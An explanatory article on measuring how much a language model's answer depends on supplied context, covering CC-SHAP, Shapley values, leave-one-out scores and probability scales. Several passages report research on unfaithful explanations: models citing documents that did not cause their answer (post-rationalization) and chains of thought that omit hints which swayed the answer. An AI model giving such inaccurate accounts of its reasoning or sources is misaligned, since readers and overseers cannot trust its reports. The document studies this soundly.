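# CC-SHAP and other context attribution metrics: measuring how much a language model's answer depends on the text it is given

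## What does it mean to say that an answer depends on the context?

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and people use it to answer questions. They often include other text with the question, such as a news article, a contract, or a page that a search engine found. The answer can draw on that text or on what the model learned in training, and it's hard to tell which from the answer alone. Context attribution metrics are meant to distinguish the two by measuring how the probability of the answer changes when parts of the supplied text are removed or masked.

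Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, used scores of this kind to build CC-SHAP, which compares how the parts of the input contribute to a model's answer with how they contribute to its explanation of that answer. CC-SHAP does not measure how much the answer depended on the supplied text. A model can score high on it even if it would have given the same answer with no document in the prompt.

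### How a model gives a probability to an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

Since every step has a probability, the whole answer has one too. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, split the prompt into a context $C$ and a query $Q$. The context is the text that the model is supposed to use, such as a retrieved document, and the query is the question itself. The probability of an answer $R$ with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with everything before it in view:

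$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

If an answer has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.8, the probability of the answer is their product, 0.72. Long answers get tiny probabilities even when every token is likely (a hundred tokens at 0.9 each come to about 0.00003), so researchers usually work with logarithms. An answer probability of 0.72 is the chance that the model writes exactly those tokens, not the chance that the answer is true.

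This formula is useful for context attribution because $R$ can stay fixed while $C$ changes. Suppose the model has answered a question about a ten-sentence article, and an experimenter wants to know how the fourth sentence affected the answer. The experimenter deletes that sentence, gives the model the shortened article, the question and the original answer, and measures the probability the model now assigns to that answer. Researchers call the deletion an ablation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the units they delete sources, which can be documents, paragraphs, sentences or single words. Context attribution means giving each source a score for its importance to the answer.

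### Knowledge in the prompt and knowledge in the weights

Parametric knowledge, sometimes called in-weight knowledge, is what a model learned in training and stores in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. It makes any ablation harder to interpret. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and supplies a document which states that the capital is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin". The answer would be the same whether the model took it from the document or had already learned it in training, in which case the document changed nothing.

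Ablation, which here means removing the document from the prompt and measuring the answer's probability again, can help show whether the answer depends on the document. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with the document and 0.97 without it. The document added almost nothing. (The figures are made up, but a well-known capital should behave roughly like this.) If a leaflet says that a small museum closes at nine on Thursdays, and the probability of "nine" is 0.95 with the leaflet and 0.02 without it, then the answer came from the leaflet.

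In the Berlin case, the document is relevant despite its near-zero score, because it contains the fact that the question asks for. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes between what a passage's text contributes to an answer and what the knowledge in it contributes. Deleting a passage tests only the contribution of its text. The two contributions differ under knowledge overlap, where the context repeats what the model's weights already hold.

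### Causing an answer and supporting it

Two research communities use the word "attribution" for different things. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, called these corroborative and contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution looks for sources that support a statement. Depending on the standard chosen, a source supports a statement if it contains the statement word for word, contains a passage that the statement paraphrases, or logically implies it. The model doesn't matter under any of these standards, because the same sources would corroborate the statement if a different model had produced it.

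Contributive attribution means finding the sources that made the model produce the statement, so it requires a counterfactual. Worledge and colleagues define it for training data, asking how the output would differ if the model had never trained on a given document. The version that matters here, which they suggest only in an appendix, is to ask what the output would have been if the source had been missing from the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built their method on this version. It is far easier to test, because deleting a paragraph from a prompt takes one more run of the model, while deleting a document from the training data means training again.

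A passage can contribute to an answer without corroborating it, as when a model misreads it. Suppose an article reports that a company's profit fell by 12 million euros to 40 million, and a model, when someone asks for the profit, answers "12 million". A search for corroborating sources would find nothing in the article that supports this answer. But the sentence about the profit plainly caused it, because without that sentence the model would have no reason to produce that figure. A contributive method would point to the sentence, and a reader who checked it would find the mistake. The Berlin document is the reverse case, because it fully corroborates the answer but may have contributed nothing to it.

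This matters in practice because many systems now attach citations to their answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search component fetches documents and places them in the prompt. The model then answers from them, often adding a marker after each sentence that points to a document. Most readers will assume that the marker shows where the sentence came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes how this assumption can fail. The model may produce the answer from its parametric knowledge and then add a correct citation to a document that had no causal effect on the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They define a faithful citation as one that points to a document in the context that both supports the statement (corroborative) and causally affects it (contributive).

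To test for the failure, they had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere built for RAG, answer questions with citations. Then they copied a short statement from an answer into another document, where it did not belong, and ran the model again. The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it had previously identified that document as relevant but not cited it, and in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random.

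The 57% may be higher than is typical for language models. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control run in which nothing was planted. The model's citations followed the planted words for 14.0% and 14.8% of statements on two of their four datasets, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on the fourth. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 57%, since the models differ and Wallat and colleagues counted only the new answers in which the old statement reappeared.

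In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then appended four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger passage was still in the prompt.

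Khan and Bhuyan conclude that the model cited a passage it had not used, which goes slightly beyond what they measured. The model had given the same answer before the four words were added, so it did not need them. But once they were in the prompt, they may well have contributed, because "Heath Ledger plays the" is most of an answer. Wallat and colleagues concede that their own test has a related limitation, since it assumes that the planted text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. Both experiments do show that a citation can change when the answer doesn't, which is reason enough not to treat citations as evidence of what caused the answer. Finding the causes requires removing text and measuring how the probability of the answer changes.

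### Explanations, and what it would take for one to be faithful

A citation is a very short explanation. Models also write longer ones, and the order in which they write them matters. In a post-hoc explanation the answer comes first. Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate this with the factorial of 3: the model answers "6" and then adds that 1 × 2 × 3 is 6. In a chain of thought the model writes the reasoning first, working out that 3! is 1 × 2 × 3 and that this makes 6, and gives its answer at the end. The reasoning is then part of the text from which the model computes the answer, so it can at least influence the answer. A post-hoc explanation comes too late for that. (Some authors use "post-hoc" more widely, for any technique that interprets an existing model from outside.)

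Either kind of explanation can sound right and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

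Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging an explanation's faithfulness by asking people to rate it or by checking whether it helps them in their work. People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

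They also argue for judging how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, rather than treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation that people can read simplifies what goes on in the model, so almost any method will fail on some input.

Nobody can check a model's explanation directly against the process that produced its answer, so researchers have tested what they can observe. In one test, devised by Miles Turpin and colleagues, the prompt contains a hint that the user favours a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but the chain of thought never mentions it, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests, including their own CC-SHAP, measure self-consistency, which is agreement between a model's answer and its explanation as seen from inputs and outputs. They consider self-consistency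 necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model might produce its answer by one internal process and its explanation by another, and the two might still agree whenever they were tested.

### How much, which parts, and the same parts?

With these terms in place, "the answer depends on the context" turns out to cover several claims, and each needs its own measurement.

The total effect measures, in a single number, how much an answer depends on the whole context. It is the probability of the answer (or some transform of it, such as the logarithm) with the whole context in the prompt, minus the same quantity with the context removed and the question unchanged.

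Context attribution, in the strict sense, measures which parts of the context an answer depends on by giving each part, or source, a score. The crudest way to get the scores is to delete one source at a time and measure how much the answer changes. A more careful way is to compute Shapley values, which average a source's effect over all the orders in which the sources could be added.

We may also want to know whether a model's explanation depends on the same parts of the input as its answer. The model assigns a probability to the explanation, as it does to any text, so the same kind of ablation can score each part of the input for its effect on the explanation. CC-SHAP compares these scores with the scores for the answer. It first rescales each set by its overall size, so the comparison doesn't reflect how much the answer or the explanation depends on the input.

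A toy example shows the difference. Suppose the museum leaflet and the Berlin document have two sentences each. In the leaflet, sentence 1 gives the Thursday closing time and sentence 2 mentions concerts on Thursday evenings. In the Berlin document, sentence 1 names the capital and sentence 2 praises the nightlife. All the values are invented, and for simplicity each answer and each explanation depends on only one sentence.

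| Case | Answer probability without context | Answer probability with context | Answer depends on | Explanation depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum, explained by the stated closing time | 0.02 | 0.95 | sentence 1 | sentence 1 |
| Museum, explained by the concerts | 0.02 | 0.95 | sentence 1 | sentence 2 |
| Capital of Germany, explained by the document | 0.97 | 0.99 | sentence 1 | sentence 1 |

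The two museum cases have the same total effect, and the German case has a much smaller one. A CC-SHAP-style comparison instead gives high agreement to the first museum case and the German case, and low agreement to the museum case where the model cites the concerts as its reason. CC-SHAP itself scores every input token, including those in the question, so its values would be less clear-cut. The explanation in the German case, "because the document says so", gets high agreement even though the model would almost certainly have said "Berlin" without the document.

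## How are Shapley values computed for the parts of a prompt?

Shapley values come from game theory, where they measure how much each player contributed to a payoff that several players earned together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in a 1953 paper. Roth's *Introduction to the Shapley Value* describes that paper as a proposal for putting a number on the value of playing a game.

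The sharing is hard because what a player adds depends on who is already there. An interpreter, for example, may make a deal possible between people who speak different languages, but adds nothing if they share one. Shapley's solution is to average what a player adds over such situations. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains the value as what a player can expect to add to a randomly formed coalition (any group of the players).

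*Measuring the Contributions of Vision and Text Modalities in Multimodal Transformers* (Pârcălăbescu, 2024) applies Shapley values to machine learning by treating the parts of a model's input as the players and the model's prediction as the payoff. In context attribution, the players are the sources, and the payoff is the value function $v(S)$, the probability of a fixed answer when the prompt contains only the question and the sources in the set $S$.

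Game theorists normally assume that an empty coalition has a value of zero, as *Advances in Value Theory* does, but a model with no context can still produce the answer by guessing or from its training. So $v$ of the empty set is usually above zero, and Shapley values divide up only the change from that value to the value with the full context.

### Three sentences, worked by hand

Suppose someone asks what a museum charges its members on Thursdays, and the context has three sentences. Sentence A says that members pay half price on Thursdays, B says that a full-price ticket costs 14 euros, and C says that the museum opened in 1974. The model has answered "7 euros". The question stays in the prompt throughout and is not a player. (In CC-SHAP its tokens would be players too.)

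The answer has a probability of 0.10 when the prompt contains none of the sentences, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone, and 0.90 with A and B together. Adding C never changes the probability. These numbers are invented to illustrate a common pattern, in which the answer follows from A and B together but not from either alone.

Now add the sentences one at a time. In the order A, B, C, sentence A raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.30, so it adds 0.20. B then raises it from 0.30 to 0.90 and adds 0.60, and C adds nothing. If B goes in before A, B adds only 0.10 and A adds 0.70. Three sentences have six possible orders:

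| Order of adding | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 |

The orders exist only in the calculation. Whichever sentences are in the prompt at a given step appear there in their original sequence.

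### The general formula

With more sources, listing every order is wasteful, because many orders share the same step. In the table, A joins an empty context twice, and both times it adds 0.20. The standard formula groups such steps together. For source $i$ out of $N$ sources, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

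The sum runs over every set $S$ of sources that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of sources in $S$. The term in brackets is what $i$ adds to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the sources in which exactly the sources in $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the sources before $i$, $(N-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, and $N!$ orderings of all the sources.

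For sentence A, the possible sets are the empty set, {B}, {C} and {B, C}. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and A adds 0.20, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.70 to them, so the weighted sum is again 0.45.

Parcalabescu and Frank print a slightly different weight. They divide each bracket by $(N-1)!/(|S|!(N-|S|-1)!)$, the number of sets of size $|S|$ that leave out $i$. This averages the differences within each set size but then adds up the averages for the $N$ sizes, whereas the standard formula averages those too. Every value is therefore $N$ times too large. A, B and C would get 1.35, 1.05 and 0, and their total of 2.40 contradicts the paper's statement that the values add up to the change in the prediction. Pârcălăbescu's dissertation has the same formula. The missing $1/N$ is probably a slip in the write-up, and it doesn't affect CC-SHAP, which divides each value by the sum of all the absolute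 values, so the extra factor of $N$ cancels.

### What the axioms mean for a prompt

Shapley derived this average from axioms that a fair division should satisfy. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the formula as the only one that satisfies them. Most presentations, including Parcalabescu and Frank's, list four properties.

Efficiency means that the values add up to the whole payoff. For a prompt, the scores of all the sources add up to the answer probability with every source present minus the probability with none. In the museum example, this total context effect is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Because the scores add up to this total, it is meaningful to say that A accounts for 0.45 of the 0.80. Both the total and the shares would be different on a logarithmic scale.

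Symmetry requires that interchangeable players get equal values. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, call two players interchangeable if they contribute the same amount to every coalition of the others. Whether two sources in a prompt are interchangeable therefore depends on their effects, not their wording. Even two copies of the same sentence may not be interchangeable, because a model can respond more strongly to the copy nearer the question.

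The dummy axiom gives a value of zero to a player that never adds anything, like sentence C. In practice, deleting even an irrelevant sentence usually shifts a language model's probabilities a little, so most irrelevant sources get scores near zero but not exactly zero.

Additivity means that if a payoff is a sum, a player's value for the total is the sum of the player's values for the parts. Pârcălăbescu gives the example of a soccer match, where a player's value is the sum of their values for the two halves. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so when the payoff is log-probability, a source's value for the whole answer is the sum of its values for the tokens.

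The uniqueness result is a reason to use Shapley values only if the axioms suit the purpose. Efficiency, the axiom that the values must add up to the total effect of the context, is useful for dividing that effect among the parts. It isn't needed to find out how the answer would change if a certain paragraph were missing, which can be measured much more simply by comparing the model's output with and without that paragraph.

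### Leaving out one sentence at a time

That simpler calculation is the leave-one-out score, the drop in the value function when the experimenter removes one source and keeps the others. Removing A lowers the probability of "7 euros" from 0.90 to 0.20, removing B lowers it to 0.30, and removing C leaves it at 0.90.

| Sentence | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.70 |
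| B | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.80 | 1.30 |

The leave-one-out scores add up to 1.30, although the whole context raised the probability by only 0.80. A alone adds 0.20 and B alone adds 0.10, so the remaining 0.50 appears only when both are present. Deleting either one removes that 0.50, so the leave-one-out scores include it twice, which is why their sum is 0.50 too high. The Shapley values include it once, split evenly, so A gets 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 and B gets 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35.

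Jackson and colleagues use an extreme version of this to motivate the Shapley value in their course on game theory. If the players earn 1 together and nothing when anyone is missing, the group loses 1 when any player leaves, but it doesn't earn enough to pay every player that amount. With ten players, the leave-one-out scores add up to 10, while the Shapley values are 0.1 each and add up to 1.

Leave-one-out scores correctly measure the effect of deleting one source from the full context. If an editor cut sentence A from the leaflet, the probability of the answer would fall by 0.70, and no single deletion from the full context would lower it by 0.45. Computing the scores for $N$ sources takes only $N+1$ model runs. But the scores can also understate how much the answer depends on a source. If two passages state the same fact, deleting either one may change almost nothing, so both can score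 near zero even though the answer depends on having one of them.

### Approximating the average

The Shapley values in the museum example took eight model runs, one for each subset of the three sentences, including the empty subset and the full one. In general, $N$ sources have $2^N$ subsets. Ten sentences therefore need 1,024 runs, which is feasible. Scoring each token in a forty-token prompt would need about 1.1 trillion runs, or 35 years at a thousand runs a second, so methods that score individual tokens have to approximate the Shapley values.

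The approximations that CC-SHAP relies on come from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* for machine learning models in general. They noticed that several existing methods explained a prediction as a base value plus a score for each part of the input that is present. They showed that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have three properties at once. Local accuracy, also called efficiency, means that the base value and the scores add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input scores zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's score does not fall.

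Most models can't run with part of their input missing, so Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's average output given the features in $S$, with the missing features varying as they would in the data. A language model can run on a shorter text, so experimenters usually delete or mask the missing parts, and this choice affects the scores.

One of Lundberg and Lee's ways to approximate the values, Kernel SHAP, turns the problem into a regression. The experimenter measures $v$ for a number of subsets and then finds the base value and scores that best reproduce the measurements by weighted least squares. A subset of size $|S|$ gets the weight

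$$\frac{N-1}{\binom{N}{|S|}\,|S|\,(N-|S|)}$$

so subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full count for most. With ten sources, a subset of one has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. The empty and full subsets have infinite weight, which forces the fit to match them exactly. Given all $2^N$ subsets, the regression returns the true Shapley values. In the museum example the six subsets in between have equal weights, and the best fit with scores summing to 0.80 is again 0.45, 0.35 and 0. Given only some of the subsets, it returns an estimate, and Lundberg and Lee report that it needs fewer model runs than the older sampling method for similar accuracy.

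That older method is a form of Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates an average from a random sample. The experimenter draws some orders at random, records what each source adds in each order, and averages the results. In the museum example, a single random order gives A either 0.20 or 0.70 with equal probability, so an estimate from one order is always off by 0.25. The typical error after $m$ orders is $0.25/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.05 after 25 orders and 0.025 after 100, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

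Going through a random order and then its reverse gives much better estimates with the same number of runs. In the table above, the order A, B, C gives A 0.20 and the order C, B, A gives it 0.70, which average to exactly 0.45. Each of any two sentences comes first in one direction and second in the other, so each gets half of what they add jointly. More generally, according to the documentation of SHAP, the software library that accompanies Lundberg and Lee's paper, a single forward-and-reverse pass gives exact values if sources interact at most in pairs.

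### What 2p + 1 samples can and cannot show

Parcalabescu and Frank approximate the Shapley values for a prompt of $p$ tokens by Monte Carlo, sampling $2p+1$ random subsets of the tokens. For 100 tokens, they sample 201 of the roughly $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible subsets.

CC-SHAP's $2p+1$ evaluations match the count that ModelOriented, which publishes a version of SHAP in the programming language R, gives for one forward-and-reverse pass. Such a pass starts with every part present, removes the parts one by one until none are left, then puts them back one by one. The match suggests that CC-SHAP makes a single such pass, although Parcalabescu and Frank describe the step only as random sub-sampling. If so, each token's score is the average of two measurements. If the method instead drew its subsets independently and fitted a regression, it would still have only about two measurements for each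 score it had to estimate.

A single pass is exact if tokens interact at most in pairs, but it can be wrong when three or more interact. Suppose that in a 100-token prompt the answer depends on three tokens that together make up a name, and its probability is 0.90 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each token should get 0.30. In a single pass, the forward direction credits the whole 0.90 to whichever of the three comes last in the random order, and the reverse direction credits it to whichever comes first. After averaging, those two tokens get 0.45 each and the one between them gets zero. Another random order could give the zero to a different token.

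Language depends heavily on such combinations (names, negations, numbers with units), so these errors are probably common in token scores, though their size will vary between prompts. In the three-token case, the typical error after one pass is about 0.21. Reducing it to 0.03 would take about 50 passes, or roughly 10,000 model runs, for a single prompt.

The errors are also easy to miss. The scores in the three-token case add up to 0.90, as they should. SHAP's *Permutation explainer* states that this method's approximate values always sum exactly to the difference between the model's output and its base value, however few runs are used. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

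Repeating the calculation with new random orders and looking at the spread would be more informative. The R function *permshap* has this built in. By default, it computes exact values for up to eight features. With more features, it keeps sampling until the values are precise enough and reports their standard errors. The Python library, according to ModelOriented, does neither. To make the two versions behave alike, ModelOriented suggests settings that amount to $p$ passes instead of one, or 20,100 runs for 100 tokens.

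Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP three times on 100 examples from one task, with seven models, and found very little variation in the results. They attribute this to the input contributions, which stay almost the same even when the model words its explanation differently from run to run. This is more reassuring about CC-SHAP's averages than about the scores of individual tokens, because random errors largely cancel in an average over 100 examples. Repeating the runs also wouldn't reveal a consistent bias. If the scores for the answer and the scores for the explanation contain independent errors, the two sets will tend to look less alike than they are in every run.

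More passes would help, but each one adds about $2p$ model runs, and Parcalabescu and Frank report that CC-SHAP already takes around four minutes per example.

### Answers with several tokens

In the museum example, the whole answer "7 euros" had a single probability. The simplest way to handle an answer of any length is to use the probability of the whole answer, or its logarithm, as the value function. This gives each source one score.

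Parcalabescu and Frank compute a separate set of scores for each token of the answer and combine them afterwards. For the token at position $t$, the value function is the model's probability for that token, given the input and the part of the answer that comes before it. Each input token $j$ gets a Shapley value $\phi_j^t$, which they turn into a contribution ratio by dividing by the sum of the absolute values of all the input tokens' scores:

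$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}$$

The ratio lies between −1 and 1 and is negative if the input token makes the output token less likely. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the score of input token $j$ is its average ratio over those tokens, $c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_j^t$. The same formula gives the scores for an explanation, averaged over the explanation's tokens.

Because the division comes before the averaging, every output token counts equally, even if the input had little effect on it. Some tokens are almost determined by the ones before them. Suppose the first token of a two-token answer has the Shapley values from the museum example, 0.45, 0.35 and 0. The second token is nearly certain whatever the context, and its values are 0.001 for A, 0 for B and −0.003 for C.

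| Sentence | Ratio for token 1 | Ratio for token 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.4375 | 0 | 0.22 |
| C | 0 | −0.75 | −0.38 |

C's only effect was to lower one probability by 0.003, yet its score is larger than B's in absolute value. Adding the Shapley values of the two tokens before dividing would have given C a score of about −0.004. But with that method, a few tokens with large effects would almost entirely determine the scores for a long explanation.

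Parcalabescu and Frank warn in an appendix that output tokens with very small input contributions can ruin the average once the division has enlarged those contributions. They added a check to their code for output tokens on which the input has little or no effect overall, cases they describe as extremely rare. A token just above the check's threshold would still count as much as the one that carries the answer.

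## How is the total effect of the context on an answer measured?

CC-SHAP's contribution ratios don't show how much the answer's probability changed overall. Finding that out takes two model runs, one with the context $C$ and one without it, while the question $Q$ and the answer $R$ stay fixed. In terms of probability, the total context effect is

$$p(R \mid C, Q) - p(R \mid Q)$$

By the efficiency property, the Shapley values of the context sources add up to the same number. This is because, in any order of adding the sources, each step starts where the previous one ended, so the steps add up to the whole change from no context to the full context. In the museum example they add up to 0.80 in every order, and so do their averages, which are the Shapley values:

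$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i = v(\{1,\dots,N\}) - v(\varnothing) = p(R \mid C, Q) - p(R \mid Q)$$

Measuring the total effect in that example takes only two of the eight runs, one with the empty context and one with the full context. The other six help divide the total among the sentences. Measuring the total still takes two runs when the context has a hundred sentences.

### When the question is a player too

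The last step of the equation holds only if the question stays in every ablated prompt, so that the empty set means the question alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set up their ablations this way. In CC-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank treat the question's tokens as players too, so the values add up to the change from a prompt without any input tokens, and that change includes the effect of the question.

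The values of the context tokens alone no longer add up to the total context effect. Suppose the whole context is one player and the whole question is another. The model gave "nine" a probability of 0.95 with the museum leaflet and the question, and 0.02 with only the question, so the total context effect is 0.93. Suppose also that the probability would be 0.05 with only the leaflet and 0 with neither. The leaflet then adds 0.05 if it goes in first and 0.93 if it goes in second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.49. The question gets 0.46. The leaflet gets only about half of the total context effect because the answer needs both the leaflet and the question, and they split what they add jointly.

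The Shapley value can also overstate the document's effect. "Berlin" had a probability of 0.97 with the question alone and 0.99 with the document added. If the document alone raised the probability from near zero to 0.10, its Shapley value would be the average of 0.10 and 0.02, or 0.06, which is three times its effect once the question is there. Scoring individual tokens would change these numbers somewhat. CC-SHAP compares contributions across the whole input, so this is not a fault in the metric, but measuring the total effect of the context requires a separate run with the question and no context.

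### Probabilities, logarithms and odds

Different ways of comparing the two probabilities can give very different impressions. Suppose the context raises one answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.90 and another's from 0.90 to 0.99.

| Scale | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.99 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.80 | 0.09 | How much more often will the model give this answer? |
| Log-probability | 3.2 bits | 0.14 bits | How many times likelier did the answer become? |
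| Logit (log-odds) | 4.4 | 2.4 | By what factor did the odds of this answer against all others rise? |
| Fraction of possible increase | 0.89 | 0.90 | How much of the remaining room did the context fill? |

A difference in probability is the easiest measure to interpret. In a hundred sampled answers, the context would produce about 80 more of the first answer and 9 more of the second. The difference is less useful for long answers. If the context raises the probability of a whole paragraph from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-10}$, the difference is practically zero, although the paragraph has become ten billion times more likely.

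The change in an answer's log-probability measures the ratio of its probability with the context to its probability without it. Each doubling adds one bit, so the first answer, which became 9 times as likely, gained 3.2 bits, and the second, which became 1.1 times as likely, gained 0.14 bits. An answer that starts at a probability of 0.90 can gain at most 0.15 bits, so a small gain may mean that the context had little effect or that the answer was already likely without it.

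The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the first case the odds go from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase, and in the second from 9:1 to 99:1, an 11-fold increase. The second change is much larger on this scale than in bits because the chance of any other answer fell from 10% to 1%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use logits because they fit a linear model to their ablation results, and a linear model can predict any number. Logits can also take any value, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. The drawback is that a rise from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the logit, almost as much as a rise from 0.90 to 0.99, even though it would change only 9 answers in 10,000.

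Confusingly, "logit" also means the raw score that a model computes for each token before converting the scores to probabilities. Adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a change in one token's raw score is hard to interpret. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object to raw logit differences partly because they are not normalised. Their alternative is the last scale in the table. It divides an increase in probability by the largest increase that was possible, and a decrease by the largest possible decrease:

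$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0} \ \text{ if } p_1 \ge p_0, \qquad \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_0} \ \text{ otherwise}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without the context and $p_1$ the probability with it. On this scale the two cases are practically equal.

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for changing how much models use their context, applies the same formula. In one example, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters completes the sentence "The White Stripes originated in". Without context, "Detroit" has a probability of 0.53. A sentence stating the fact raises it to 0.99, which gives a score of 0.99 when calculated from the unrounded probabilities. An irrelevant sentence, claiming that the manga *Tsubasa: Reservoir Chronicle* was created in Denmark, lowers it to 0.01, for a score of −0.97. So the total effect can be large and negative even when the context has nothing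 to do with the question. With the irrelevant sentence, the most probable next word became "Michigan", Detroit's state, so the context may have changed the answer's phrasing more than what the model would say about the band's origin.

Even after this rescaling, the score still depends on the starting probability. An answer that ends at 0.90 scores 0.89 if it started at 0.10, but only 0.50 if it started at 0.80. Hagström and colleagues suspect this is why some fine-tuned models did so badly on this measure in *CUB*, because fine-tuning may have raised the probability of the right answer without context.

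The choice of scale also affects how Shapley values divide the total, though sometimes only slightly. In the museum example, sentence A gets 56% of the total in probability, 59% in log-probability and 56% in logits. For short answers, it is safest to report the answer's probability both with and without the context, so that readers can compute the total effect on whichever scale they need.

### When the other answers change

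All of these scales follow one fixed answer, but the context can change what else the model might say. Suppose someone asks when the museum closes on Sundays, and only three answers are possible:

| Answer | Probability without context | Probability with context |
|---|---|---|
| six | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| five | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| seven | 0.10 | 0.45 |

If the model happened to answer "six", the total effect is zero on every scale, although the context has clearly made a difference. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence) detects this by comparing the two distributions as a whole:

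$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_C \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_a P_C(a)\,\log \frac{P_C(a)}{P_0(a)}$$

Here $P_C(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ with the context and $P_0(a)$ is its probability without it. In the example, "six" contributes 0, "five" −0.15 and "seven" 0.98, for a total of 0.83 bits. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) applies the formula to next tokens and explains it as an expected gain in log-probability. Each candidate's gain is weighted by the candidate's probability with the context.

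The formula is simplest with two outcomes. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) uses this version to compare how often a model produces a feminine pronoun with a given context and with none. If every answer other than the fixed one is treated as a single alternative, the divergence is 2.5 bits for the rise from 0.10 to 0.90 and 0.10 bits for the rise from 0.90 to 0.99. But merging the other answers hides changes among them. In the Sunday example, the divergence would be zero if the only outcomes were "six" and "not six".

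KL divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether the context favoured an answer or counted against it. Some measures do have a direction, such as the score in *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025), which tracks movement toward a chosen target answer. Hagström and colleagues also point out that a change in the whole distribution may have nothing to do with what the context says. And KL divergence can become very large if an answer that was almost impossible without the context becomes likely with it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. It is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it never exceeds one bit.

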